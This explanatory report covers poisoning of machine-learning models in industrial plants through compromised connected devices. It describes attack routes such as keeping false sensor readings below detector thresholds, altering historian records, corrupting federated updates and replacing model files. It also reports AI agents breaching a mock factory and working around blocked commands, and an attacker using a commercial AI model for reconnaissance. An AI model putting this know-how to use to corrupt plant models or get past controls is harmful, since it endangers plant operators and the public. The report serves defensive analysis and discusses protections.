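# Model poisoning through connected devices in industrial plants

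## What is model poisoning, and where do models sit in a plant?

Model poisoning is an attack that changes what a machine-learning model has learned. The attacker may plant false records in the model's training data, corrupt the updates it receives, or alter its stored parameters, which are the numbers that training produces and the model uses to compute every output. The model keeps running, and most of its output may look normal.

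In factories, water works and power plants, much of the training data comes from networked devices. These devices are part of the plant's operational technology (OT). The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment. An industrial IoT device is a networked sensor, controller, camera or gateway that sends plant data to other systems or takes commands from them. Someone who takes over such a device may be able to corrupt a model without reaching the computer that runs it.

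### From the water tank to the model

The route is easiest to follow with a single reading, the water level in a tank. Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a scaled-down working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, has such a tank in its first stage and purifies about five gallons of water a minute. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) lists SWaT's six stages as taking in raw water, dosing it with chemicals, filtering it, removing chlorine, passing it through reverse osmosis, and distributing it and washing the filters. According to *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019), a sensor labeled LIT101 measures the level in the first tank, and a pump, P101, moves the water to the second stage.

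IBM's *What is operational technology (OT)?* explains that level sensors use floats, radar or ultrasound, and that a transmitter turns the measurement into a standard electrical signal. The signal goes to a controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that compares the level with a setpoint, the target value, and sends commands to pumps and valves. Each stage of SWaT has its own controller. One network connects the controllers to their sensors and actuators, and another connects the controllers to each other.

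That loop involves no learning, but a copy of the reading also goes from the controller to the supervisory software (SCADA), the operators' screens and the historian, the database that stores past readings and machine states. Many plants also have a gateway along this path, which collects readings from several instruments and forwards them to another network. An engineer later exports some weeks of records from the historian to use as the training set. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its output fits the records. The engineer then installs the model where it can receive live readings.

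A model that detects attacks typically sits in the control segment, the part of the network that also holds the SCADA computer and the historian, according to *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021). In the case they study, the attacker falsifies a reading before it reaches the controller. The controller and the model then receive the same false value, and neither has a true copy to compare it with.

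SWaT's recorded data is also a standard test set for research on industrial security. The historian logged every sensor and actuator once a second over eleven days, seven of normal running and four with attacks. *Detecting Cyberattacks in Industrial Control Systems Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives the total as 946,722 records with 51 values each. It counts 36 attacks, while *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) counts 41. The attackers intercepted data packets and changed sensor values and commands before they reached the controllers, pumps and valves, according to *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2017). These attacks targeted the water process, and the seven normal days contain no planted readings, so researchers who want to study poisoning with SWaT have to add poisoned data themselves.

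### Four uses of models

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in six other countries, sorts the uses of AI by their place in the plant. Predictive models, the kind that learn from sensors, typically run close to the process, from the field devices up to site-wide supervision. Large language models typically run in the business network above that.

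**Anomaly detection.** An anomaly detector learns from records of normal operation and raises an alert when readings depart from what it has learned. Nobody has to label the records, because the engineer assumes that all of them are normal. Kravchik and colleagues use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a stretch of readings and then tries to reconstruct it. At each moment the detector takes the largest gap, across all signals, between the reconstructed and the reported value. It raises an alert only if the smallest of these gaps within a short window exceeds the detection threshold, so that a brief spike causes no alarm. In symbols, with ŷ for the reconstruction, y for the reported values, W for the window and τ for the threshold, the condition for an alert is:

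min over times k from t − W to t of [ max over signals i of |ŷ(k, i) − y(k, i)| ] > τ

As an invented example with only one signal, suppose the model reconstructs a tank level of 60 cm, the threshold is 5 cm and the window holds three readings. If the reported levels are 67, 68 and 69 cm, the gaps are 7, 8 and 9 cm, and the detector raises an alert. If the reported levels are 61, 68 and 69 cm, it raises no alert because the smallest gap, 1 cm, is below the threshold.

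Engineers often retrain these detectors because plants change. Pumps wear and raw materials vary, and an old model becomes inaccurate. Researchers call these gradual changes in the plant itself concept drift. Kravchik and colleagues cite a study of two data sets recorded at different times on the same testbed, in which drift made the older detector useless until its developers retrained it on newer data.

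**Predictive maintenance** models estimate when a machine will need repair. They learn from the historian's readings and maintenance records. CISA describes a fictional generator whose operator wants 30 days' warning of a failure, and names premature replacement of equipment as the risk of a wrong prediction. CISA also tells operators in general to keep refining models with new plant data, so these models are likely to be retrained too, although a model that learns from failures gets new examples only when machines fail.

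**Visual quality inspection.** A camera photographs each product, and a model classifies the product as good or faulty. The model usually learns from pictures that people have labelled. A new product, lamp or camera position changes the pictures, so the plant has to collect new ones and retrain the model. An attacker has fewer chances to poison this retraining than that of a detector retrained on a fixed schedule, and someone normally looks at the new pictures to label them.

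**Choice of setpoints.** A model can learn from past settings and results which target values give the best yield or the lowest energy use. In the more cautious setup, the model only recommends a value and an operator decides. CISA urges caution with systems that influence control directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Retraining depends on how steady the process is. Kravchik and colleagues mention a related model that predicts mass flow in an industrial boiler. Its developers retrain it because the way material enters the boiler is not standardised.

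Some models are never trained on site. CISA notes that certain modern controllers run small models that arrive already trained. False readings from the plant cannot change such a model unless someone sends them to where it is trained.

### What a poisoner wants

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) defines poisoning broadly as an attack during the training stage. The most familiar form is data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or alters training records. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling Attacks in Machine Learning-based IoT Ecosystems*, identify sensor tampering as a way to do this when the data comes from connected devices.

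An attacker may just want to make the model inaccurate. Operators will soon ignore or switch off a tank detector that raises false alarms all day or misses most attacks. NIST calls this an availability attack because it takes a useful service away from the people who rely on it.

A narrower aim is to cause one chosen error. The detector learns to accept a particular event, such as a report of low water from a full tank, and otherwise works as before. The controller then keeps filling the tank, which overflows without an alert. NIST mentions detectors for industrial plants under availability attacks, but the aim it describes, keeping real attacks undetected, fits better in the category of chosen errors.

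The last aim is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches the error on. In the classic demonstration, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into the attacker's chosen class. On a production line, the same method could make an inspection model pass every part that has a certain mark. NIST observes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require the attacker to control data both in training and in use. This requirement is easier to meet in a plant if one camera supplies both.

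NIST uses the term "model poisoning" more narrowly, only for attacks in which the adversary directly controls the model or its parameters. Most research on these attacks concerns federated learning, in which devices or sites train a shared model by sending parameter updates, rather than raw data, to a server. "Update poisoning" is a clearer name for corrupting those updates.

NIST's guide to OT security lists hostile governments, terrorist groups, malicious intruders and disgruntled employees among the threats to plants. Employees and contractors have legitimate access to the plant, while outsiders have to find another way in. Once an outsider has taken over a sensor, the historian records its false readings under the sensor's own name, just as it would an insider's.

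### Poisoning or evasion?

Evasion uses crafted inputs to cause errors in a model without changing the model itself. Poisoning happens during training, while evasion happens during use. The two are harder to separate in a plant that retrains its model on live data, because inputs crafted for evasion can also become training data.

In the tank example, the true level is 60 cm and the threshold is 5 cm. An attacker who controls the sensor reports 64 cm. The gap is only 4 cm, so the detector raises no alert, and the controller acts on the wrong level. So far this is evasion, because no parameter has changed. But the historian has stored the false readings, which enter the next training set and can poison the model too. If the retrained model reconstructs 63 cm where it used to reconstruct 60 cm, a sustained report of 67 cm, which would have raised an alert before, leaves a gap of only 4 cm.

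Poisoning differs from evasion in that it changes the model itself. If the engineer restores last month's copy of the model, the effect of the poisoning disappears, but evasion remains possible for as long as the sensor sends false values. If the plant never retrains the model, false readings of this kind can only be used for evasion. An attacker may have good reason to choose poisoning even though it is slower. Kravchik and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that an attacker who controls only some of the sensors may find it very hard to do serious physical damage while evading a neural-network detector.

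*Adversarial Machine Learning based Partial-model Attack in IoT* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) reports a success rate of up to 83% for an attacker who controls 8 of 20 devices. In the simulation, the devices send readings to a fusion centre, a computer that combines them into a yes-or-no decision using a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier. The attacker can observe the centre's decisions but does not know how it makes them. The attacker uses 2,000 of the 10,000 simulated samples to train a neural network to predict the centre's decision from the captured devices' readings alone. It then falsifies those readings in selected rounds to try to flip the decision.

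The attack trains a model that belongs to the attacker. The paper doesn't describe the fusion centre retraining its classifier on the falsified readings, and the classifier stays unchanged. The attack is therefore evasion, so the 83% is not evidence about poisoning.

The figure counts successes only among the rounds in which the attacker chose to strike, and it depends on the confidence threshold used to make that choice. Luo and colleagues obtained 83% with the threshold at 0.7 and 72% at 0.75. They also describe the rule inconsistently, since in one passage the attacker strikes when its own model's confidence is low, and in another it strikes when that confidence exceeds the threshold. The readings came from random number distributions, not from a plant, and capturing 8 of 20 devices, or 40%, is a lot. The simulation does support the more modest claim that a minority of devices acting together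 can sway a combined decision when the honest devices are uncertain.

### Counting what a detector misses

Two measures recur in experiments on detectors. The false-negative rate is the share of real attacks that the detector misses. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alerts that are right (precision) with the share of attacks caught (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

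Suppose an engineer tests the tank detector on 20 attacks. It raises 24 alerts, of which 16 are for real attacks and 8 are false alarms. It misses the other 4 attacks, so the false-negative rate is 4/20, or 20%. Precision is 16/24, or 67%, recall is 16/20, or 80%, and F1 is 0.73. A lower detection threshold might catch some of the missed attacks but would also tend to cause more false alarms, which CISA associates with distracted operators and unnecessary downtime.

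If an attacker poisons the detector so that its performance worsens generally and it catches only 6 of the 20 attacks, again with 8 false alarms, the false-negative rate rises to 70% and F1 falls to 0.35. A competent engineer would notice that, and NIST says that availability poisoning usually shows up in the standard measures. If the attacker instead teaches the detector to accept just one attack that it used to catch, the overflow, the false-negative rate rises from 20% to 25% and F1 falls from 0.73 to 0.70. The engineer could mistake that change for drift, and would see it only if the test set included an overflow.

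## How can an outsider get from a connected device to a model?

To poison a plant's model, an outsider has to take over a device, or something that can send it commands, and then use that access to change what the model has learned. Surveys and government advisories cover break-ins in some detail but rarely deal with the step from device to model, so the evidence on that step comes mostly from laboratories and from how plants handle their data.

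### Ways into a device

The SANS Institute, an American security-training organisation, presented its survey *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026) in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026), 44% of respondents named internet-reachable devices as an entry route, up from 33% in 2025. The share naming the supply chain rose from 21% to 30%, and the share naming removable media from 15% to 24%.

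SANS's announcement and Help Net Security's article don't give the number of respondents. The 2025 figure of 33% also appears in a survey by SANS and the security company OPSWAT, so that survey is probably the baseline. It had 180 respondents, according to SecurityWeek's *ICS/OT Security Budgets Increasing, but Critical Areas Underfunded*. Two random samples of that size could differ by about 10 points by chance, and the rise for internet-reachable devices is 11 points. OPSWAT helped present the 2026 results and sells tools for checking removable media, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

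Connected devices may not be the most common way in. In SANS Institute's *Survey 2025 ICS OT Budget* (2025), 58% of respondents named a break-in on the office side, from which the intruder moves into the plant. In such an attack, the intruder reaches a connected device only after breaking in elsewhere.

Anyone who knows an internet-exposed device's address can try to connect to it. Estimates of the number of exposed devices differ widely. Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory counted 19.6 million distinct OT devices and services on 1.77 million internet addresses in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* (2026). The security company Bitsight found an average of about 170,000 devices a month in 2025, according to a summary in Positive Technologies' *Bitsight* (2026). The larger total includes services as well as devices,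 and several of its most common products belong to building-management systems, while Bitsight monitored only 15 industrial protocols. Neither figure shows how many of the devices supply data to a learning model.

Service firms often maintain machines remotely, over a connection that the plant keeps for them, and an intruder who steals a firm's login looks like the firm. Channel Post MEA's *21.5% of Organizations Experienced an ICS/OT Cyber Incident in Past Year* reports that half of the incidents in a separate 2025 SANS survey began with unauthorised outside access, often through such maintenance links, and that fewer than 15% of organisations had advanced controls on remote access. An intruder may sometimes get in just by asking, because staff often approve after-hours access by phone once they recognise the caller's voice. Help Net Security reports that a fifth of the 2026 respondents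 had encountered deepfakes (faked voices or video) aimed at site personnel.

An outsider can get in through the supply chain, using software that the plant installs itself. In *Attacks on Smart Manufacturing Systems*, Maggi and Pogliani studied a small production line in Milan that makes toy mobile phones with standard industrial equipment. Engineers can extend their programming software with add-ins from online stores, and a malicious add-in has full control of the engineer's computer. The software in custom industrial IoT devices contains libraries from many third parties, so the plant also depends on the security of developers it has never dealt with.

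Even a plant with no outside connection has to bring in patches and project files. They arrive on USB drives, engineers' laptops or media from a supplier, and malware can come in with them. The attacker usually can't control the malware from outside once it is in an isolated plant, which makes a slow, carefully adjusted attack on a model harder.

Once an attacker reaches a device, a password may be the only remaining obstacle. Some devices still have the factory default, which anyone can look up, and some require no password at all. Attackers can also use stolen passwords. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports that in another SANS survey, of nearly 700 people, theft of logins shared between office and plant systems tied with ransomware as the most frequently cited type of incident, at 31%.

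Physical access matters most for sensors at unstaffed sites, such as a pumping station or a stretch of pipeline. An attacker who reaches a sensor can replace it, connect to its cable or change what it measures, for instance by warming a temperature probe. In the last case, the device works correctly and sends an authentic message with a misleading value. But the attacker has to visit each sensor in person, and a single sensor is of little use unless its network connection leads further into the plant.

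### One flaw, many plants

Every unit that runs an affected software version has the same flaw, so an attacker can buy one unit, practise on it and then look for the same product elsewhere. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026) describes such searches, based on a report by the industrial-security company Dragos. Between March and July 2025, a group that Dragos calls KAMACITE scanned internet-exposed equipment in the United States for particular makes of motor drive, operator screen, power-metering module and cellular gateway. A second group, SYLVANITE, quickly exploited new flaws in widely used business and remote-access products and then handed the access to others.

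Adapting an attack from one product to another takes extra work. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* reports that researchers at the security company Forescout used AI to adapt an attack on a known flaw in one controller to a different controller. They managed to run their own code on the second controller, but they had to contribute a lot of expertise, and the last stage alone cost more than $500 in AI fees. An attempt to extend the attack left the controller unusable. An attacker who reuses a working attack on another unit of the same product avoids most of this work.

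Poisoning is harder to repeat across plants than a break-in. Two waterworks may use the same controller but have different tanks, pumps and setpoints, so a false reading that looks normal in one may raise an alert in the other. An attacker who can break into many plants still has to study each process before corrupting its model, unless the plants all run a model from the same supplier.

Dragos found that in 2025 several state-aligned groups located plants' engineering computers and copied configuration and alarm files to learn how a process responds to commands. Dragos treats this as preparation for physical disruption. The files would also help an attacker choose believable false readings to poison a model.

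### The warning about Siemens controllers

The US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency issued *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a warning about one widely used family of controllers. An NSA press release (2026) dates the warning to 19 August 2026.

The agencies describe attackers who use internet scanning services to find S7 controllers with outdated software or poor protection, and write attack scripts with the help of AI. The targets range from the S7-200 to the S7-1500 series and include safety controllers. The attackers exploit default or barely configured logins and disguise their scripts as monitoring tools. The scripts can read and change a controller's memory, configuration and control program. The agencies add that plants relying on outside service firms may not realise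 their controllers are exposed.

The agencies think the attackers are exploring plants and testing techniques so they can disrupt operations later. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University notes that the activity has mainly involved reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. The advisory doesn't name the attackers, but Infosecurity Magazine points to earlier US warnings about Iranian hackers who targeted several brands of industrial equipment.

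The access described in the advisory would be enough to begin one kind of poisoning, although the advisory concerns disruption of the process and does not list poisoning as an effect. An attacker who can change values in a controller's memory can put false readings into the historian, and so into future training data.

### An intrusion test with AI agents

On 6 October 2026, the US consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton published preliminary results of a laboratory test in which AI agents attacked a mock factory. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set in its lab* describes an isolated network in Virginia with hundreds of office and plant devices, including real controllers, supervisory software, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The operators told the agents the network's boundaries but gave them no technical documents. According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί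 για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), Booz Allen used two advanced AI models from leading providers but declined to name them.

The agents achieved all eight goals, mostly by using default passwords and the devices' own protocols. In one run, they went from breaching the outer network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Firewalls and network separation slowed or blocked some actions. One controller at first refused a stop command, and a local setting prevented a remote motor start in one run. The agents often responded by switching methods or finding another path.

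An agent found two things that matter for poisoning. First, a protective relay, which trips circuit breakers after an electrical fault, kept trying to contact a communications partner and got no response. The agent worked out how to pose as that partner. Second, one gateway in the supervisory system already had authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every controller the agent had identified. The agent concluded that it could send commands to the controllers and "make the operator screens lie" at the same time.

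Controlling such a gateway could help a poisoner who would otherwise be limited to a few sensors. With access to the path to every controller, the poisoner might falsify related readings together, so that the tank level, flow and pump state still agree. Booz Allen did not try this in its intrusion test, and the published accounts describe no attempt to change what a plant's model had learned.

The test has other limits. People approved every exploit and every action with a physical effect, Booz Allen chose the goals and the equipment, and the results still need independent replication, as Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest, since it advertises security services for plants in *OT Cybersecurity for Business*. Help Net Security's *Booz Allen’s Vellox brings AI vs. AI defense to protect critical infrastructure* (2026) presents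 the company's AI-based defence products with the same argument, that attacks now move too fast for human defenders.

One case outside the laboratory is partly similar. In May 2026 Dragos reported that an attacker had used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to map the networks of several Mexican government organisations and identify a water-sector management interface as a route towards plant equipment. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

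A poisoner needs to stay unnoticed more than to act quickly, because the false readings have to continue while the plant collects its next training data. In their study of 27 publicly disclosed incidents from 2000 to 2022, Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory found that intruders spent an average of 185 days in the phase before the attack itself. These incidents are a selected group, but they suggest that a determined intruder can stay in a network far longer than the week of normal running recorded at SWaT.

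### Four routes to the model

In the 2026 SANS survey, 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Among operational AI deployments, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection, and another 26% of respondents did not know whether theirs could. With write access, a poisoned model's bad output can reach the equipment without an operator acting on it, though the access doesn't in itself make the model easier to poison.

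An attacker with a foothold in the plant can change a model in four ways, which differ in the access they require and how soon the model changes.

| Route | Smallest foothold needed | When the model changes | How far the effect reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| False live readings | One sensor, controller or gateway whose data goes into training | At the next retraining | Models trained on that device's data |
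| Altered stored records or labels | An account that can change the historian, an exported training file or the labels | At the next retraining | Every model trained on those records |
| Corrupted federated updates | One participating device or site | In the next training round | Every participant that receives the shared model |
| Replaced model file or update package | Write access to the file on a device, or to a system that builds or delivers updates | When the device loads the new file | One device, or every device that receives the package |

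Sending false live readings requires the least access to computers. The attacker controls a device or the network next to it, and the plant's own software carries the false values to the historian. In the Milan laboratory, Maggi and Pogliani found that controllers, operator screens and production-management software exchanged unencrypted messages, which makes forgery easier to attempt. To escape detection, the false values must stay within the sensor's permitted range, roughly agree with neighbouring sensors, remain below the existing detector's threshold and look normal to an engineer reviewing the training data. Kravchik and colleagues tested this route experimentally.

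Altering stored records takes more access but gives the attacker more freedom. A captured sensor can add new readings but can't change old ones, so the attacker uses it to reach the historian, or the computer where engineers prepare and label the data, and needs an account there with permission to make changes. That account could let the attacker alter months of readings from sensors that nobody has touched, or mark pictures of faulty products as good. Maggi and Pogliani showed that a slight change to a neighbouring system, the production-management database, could lead to damaged goods. Restricted accounts, logs of changes and separate backups all make tampering harder. The Siemens advisory also recommends one-way links for historians where appropriate, which let data leave the control network but let nothing back in. Such a link protects the controllers, but if engineers train the model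 on a copy of the historian on the office network, an intruder there can still change the copy.

An attacker can corrupt federated updates only where several devices or sites train a model together. The attacker needs to control one participant or steal its credentials, and can then send harmful parameter changes directly, without falsifying any readings. The server can't inspect the records behind an update, but it can verify the sender, limit or reject updates that differ greatly from the others, and test the combined model before distributing it. Verifying the sender doesn't stop a captured device, because its credentials are valid. Researchers have measured in simulations how one participant's influence depends on the number of others and on how the server combines the updates.

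### Replacing the model file

A trained model is a file that contains the parameters and a description of how to combine them. It may come with settings such as the scale of each sensor and the detection threshold. An engineer installs the file, alone or in an update package with other software, on the computer, gateway or camera that will run it. The device loads the file into memory and uses it until someone installs another.

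A change to the model file takes effect as soon as the device loads the file, so an attacker who can make one doesn't have to keep false readings believable for weeks or wait for retraining. This also works against a model that the plant never retrains, such as one that came already trained in a controller.

In the tank example, the detector expected a level of 60 cm and had a threshold of 5 cm, so reports of 67, 68 and 69 cm raised an alert. If the attacker raises the stored threshold to 10 cm, the same reports raise no alert. This change is crude because it makes the detector less sensitive to every kind of departure, including those unrelated to the attack. A more careful attacker would alter the parameters so that the detector misses the overflow but still catches most other events.

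An attacker needs administrator rights, or another way to write to the device's storage, to change the model file on the device itself. In a laboratory, one of Booz Allen's agents gained administrator rights on the robotic arm. A change made this way affects only one device, and the next genuine update will probably overwrite it. One device may still be enough if it is a gateway that runs the detector for a whole production line.

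An attacker can instead change the package before the device receives it. A model may pass through the computer that trains it, a store of finished versions, a supplier's update server and an engineer's laptop on its way to the plant floor. An attacker who controls the supplier's server could send an altered model to every customer at once, however much their plants differ.

A captured sensor is of little use for reaching a supplier, so the attacker would have to break into the supplier separately. The engineer's workstation is a more realistic target from inside the plant. Maggi and Pogliani's malicious add-in, for example, runs on that workstation and can secretly alter the programs that engineers load onto industrial robots. If the engineers also install models from there, an attacker could tamper with the models in the same way.

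Making a working replacement file takes skill. The altered file has to accept the same inputs and produce the same kind of output, or the software will fail and someone will investigate. The easiest starting point is a copy of the genuine file, but changing one behaviour while leaving the rest intact is difficult without the training data, which the attacker may not have.

*Model Poisoning Attack Against Neural Network Interpreters in IoT Devices* (2024) proposes an attack that requires neither the original training data nor data with the same statistical distribution. Earlier attacks needed one or the other, which is often impractical on IoT devices with little storage and computing power. The attack targets the interpreter, a program that estimates which inputs were responsible for a model's output. When a tank detector raises an alert, for example, an interpreter might highlight the level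 sensor so that the operator knows where to look.

The researchers altered the model so that the interpreter gave the explanation they wanted, while the model performed almost as well as before. They tested the attack on three real-world data sets, and it also affected four other interpreters that they did not directly target. In a plant, an attack like this could leave an alert in place but send the maintenance crew to the wrong pump. An engineer who only measured the detector's accuracy would be unlikely to notice.

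The experiment starts with a model the attacker can already alter, so it provides no evidence about how easily an outsider could get hold of one. Making a detector miss a chosen attack is also a different task from misleading an interpreter, and the experiment doesn't show that it can be done without data.

The usual protection against a replaced file is a digital signature. The publisher runs the package through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The device calculates the fingerprint of the package it receives and uses the publisher's public key to check the signature against it. If an attacker has changed even one parameter, the check fails and the device should refuse the package.

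How much signing helps depends on what the publisher signs and when the device checks the signature. A maker might sign the device's firmware, its built-in software, while engineers copy the model across as an unsigned data file. If the device checks a package only at installation, an intruder with administrator rights can edit the model afterwards. An attacker who controls the signing computer can produce a valid signature for anything. A signature also shows only where a model came from, so a model that an engineer unknowingly trained on poisoned readings still gets a valid one.

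The Siemens advisory recommends comparing controllers' firmware versions with a trusted backup, or "gold copy", and testing updates in a development environment before installing them in production. Engineers could treat models similarly by storing the approved file's fingerprint on a separate computer and regularly comparing it with the fingerprint of the file on the device. This check should catch even the interpreter attack, which an accuracy test would probably miss. It is less useful for a model that the device keeps retraining, because retraining legitimately changes the file.

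Few organisations seem to have tested protections for their models. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports a 2026 survey by Takepoint Research in which just over a third of respondents had controls meant to protect AI tools and models against manipulation, crafted inputs or supply-chain compromise. Only 7.6% were very confident in their controls because they had tested them. The question covered much more than model files. Nozomi co-sponsored the survey and sells security products for plants.

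## Why do known weaknesses in plant devices stay open for so long?

Most of the flaws that attackers exploit already have a patch, a piece of code that corrects the flaw. *NIS Investments 2025* (2025), a survey by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, cites data showing that attackers began to use about a third of exploited flaws on or just after the day of disclosure, and the other two thirds later, when a patch was available. An office computer can install a patch overnight and restart, but in a plant the same job can take months, and some owners decide against it. The delay helps a poisoner, who needs lasting access to a device.

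### One patch, step by step

Suppose the maker of the tank's pump controller announces a flaw and publishes a patch. The plant's engineers have to find out whether they own the affected model and version. Huff, Gandu and Novák observe in *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (2025) that most organisations struggle to keep a complete list of their plant devices. They also found that 74% of the manufacturers' security notices they examined were ordinary web pages. Only 12% were in the current standard format that software can compare with an inventory, so someone usually has to read the notice and check by hand. The controller may also be inside a packaged machine, such as a chemical dosing unit, that carries another company's name.

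Next, the engineers often need a supplier's approval. NIST notes that an OT system is usually supported by a single vendor, which usually makes the software changes because the control algorithms are specialised and the hardware may be non-standard. If the company that built the control system has approved only certain combinations of versions, a plant that installs the patch before it is approved may lose the company's support.

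The engineers then test the patch away from the process, ideally on a spare controller that runs the same program. They feed the controller simulated tank levels and check that it starts and stops the pump at the same points as before. They should also check that the readings still reach the historian in the same units and at the same intervals. A change in either would not disturb the pump, but it could make the anomaly detector raise false alarms.

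Once a patch has been tested, NIST advises plants to install it during a planned outage, which they often have to schedule days or weeks ahead. A plant that runs continuously may stop for maintenance only once a year. A plant with a standby controller may be able to patch the standby, switch over to it and then patch the other controller without stopping. *ICSPatch* (2022) describes a way to correct a flaw in a controller's program while the program is running. The researchers' software located the flaw in under a minute in most laboratory tests and applied the patch during the controller's idle time. They tried it on a desalination process with real control hardware, but it is still far from something a plant manager would trust on a live line.

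When the stop begins, operators bring the process to a safe state, for instance by closing the tank's inlet valve. An engineer saves the controller's program and settings, then installs the patch. If the controller is in a remote pumping station, someone may have to drive there.

Before restarting the process, the engineers check the alarms and the interlocks, which are automatic rules that stop equipment when it becomes dangerous. They raise the level signal and confirm that the inlet valve still closes before the tank overflows. Then they restart the process and watch it for a while.

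If something goes wrong, the engineers roll back by restoring the earlier software and settings. NIST recommends testing the rollback in advance and keeping a second copy of the backups off site. The rollback also has to finish before the plant restarts. If it takes an hour and the plant must restart after four, the engineers have to decide by the end of the third hour whether to keep the patch. Some devices do not allow an older version to be loaded, so the engineers can only go back by swapping in a spare unit.

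### Equipment that outlives its support

According to NIST, office computer components last three to five years, OT components last 10 to 15, and a whole OT system can last more than 20. A controller can therefore keep running its pump correctly for a decade after its maker has stopped writing patches for it. Many OT systems also run versions of operating systems that the vendor no longer supports, and engineers can't install a newer version if the machine's own software won't run on it.

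Makers give small devices enough memory and computing power for their industrial task, which may leave no room for added security functions. There may be no antivirus software for a controller. Some simple sensors have no update mechanism, so the owner can only replace them or keep using them with the flaw. Even when a patch exists and fits the device, certification can hinder its installation. If an assessor approved a safety controller with one particular software version, a small change can require new tests and paperwork.

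Replacing the equipment would solve most of this, but a new controller may need different wiring and a rewritten program, and the plant has to retest everything. Jonathan Brandt of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, argued in 2026 that managers put off replacement because it is costly and risky for operations. He also pointed out that engineers, IT staff, outside vendors and senior managers share responsibility for OT security, which leaves gaps in accountability. For example, the person who would have to approve stopping production may not be held responsible for a break-in.

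Machine learning can make an old device easier to reach. To collect data for a predictive-maintenance model, a plant may fit a new gateway to a controller that previously had no connection beyond its own production line. The controller still has its old flaws, even if the gateway is up to date.

### How long plants take

ENISA's survey has the best figures from an organisation with nothing to sell. It asked 1,080 professionals from organisations in critical sectors across the EU, 83% of them large enterprises, how long they take on average to patch critical flaws in their critical assets. Overall, 28% said more than three months, and among small and medium-sized organisations the share was 51%. ENISA also reports in its text that 63% take a month or longer, although the counts in its chart come to about 60%. The figure in its 2022 survey was 56%. Because the samples differ, this is only weak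 evidence that patching has become slower, but there is no sign that it has become faster.

The question covered office and plant systems together, and plants are probably slower than the combined figures suggest. ENISA partly blames old systems and OT that owners can't take offline. 27% of respondents named these as their main obstacle to meeting the EU's security rules, though that question did not single out patching. Among companies that manage IT services for others, 45% take more than three months to patch, which is more worrying because service firms often connect to plants remotely.

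Rodda and Mavroudis (2025), in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, used Shodan, a search engine for connected equipment, to find 68,243 OT devices on the public internet. Many devices revealed their software version, and some of those versions had critical flaws that had been public for years. They suggest that owners leave such flaws unpatched to avoid downtime, but they present this as conjecture. The count includes some decoys that security researchers had set up to attract attackers. Owners who leave a controller open to the internet are probably also less careful about patching, so the real devices are unlikely to be typical.

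Surveys that focus on plants mostly come from companies that sell security products. The OT security company TXOne Networks surveyed 150 senior executives in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia for its 2024 report. According to SecurityWeek's *Organizations Still Not Patching OT Due to Disruption Concerns*, 85% of the organisations did not patch regularly, and most patched quarterly or less often. The executives blamed a lack of staff or expertise (48%), fear of disruption (47%), and a lack of vendor support or patch testing (43%). These figures are too close to rank with only 150 respondents, but the range of reasons suggests that reducing the cost of stoppages alone wouldn't solve the problem.

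TXOne Networks' *The Legacy OT Dilemma Part 2* (2026) reports a later survey of 550 senior decision-makers in six European countries. Six in ten said that old versions of Windows made up at least half of their OT environment. The most common barrier to replacing them was compatibility with old equipment (54%), ahead of cost (38%) and the risk of downtime (35%). TXOne sells protection for old Windows computers, so it gains if readers decide to protect them rather than replace them.

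### Stop now or wait?

An owner who has a tested patch still has to decide when to install it. In the following example, every figure is illustrative except the average cost of an incident. Patching the tank's controller requires a four-hour stop, and each hour of lost production costs $50,000, so patching now costs $200,000. Waiting for the next planned stop costs nothing extra, because the plant will be standing still anyway. But it leaves a chance p that an attacker uses the flaw before then and causes an incident with a cost of L. Waiting is cheaper if

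p × L < $200,000

For L, the owner could use $4.56 million, the average cost of incidents that affected OT in IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, as reported in McMillen's *The Operational Technology Threat Landscape*. The break-even point is then $200,000 / $4,560,000, or 4.4%. If p is 3%, the expected cost of waiting is $136,800, so waiting is cheaper. If p is 6%, the expected cost rises to $273,600, and it is cheaper to stop now.

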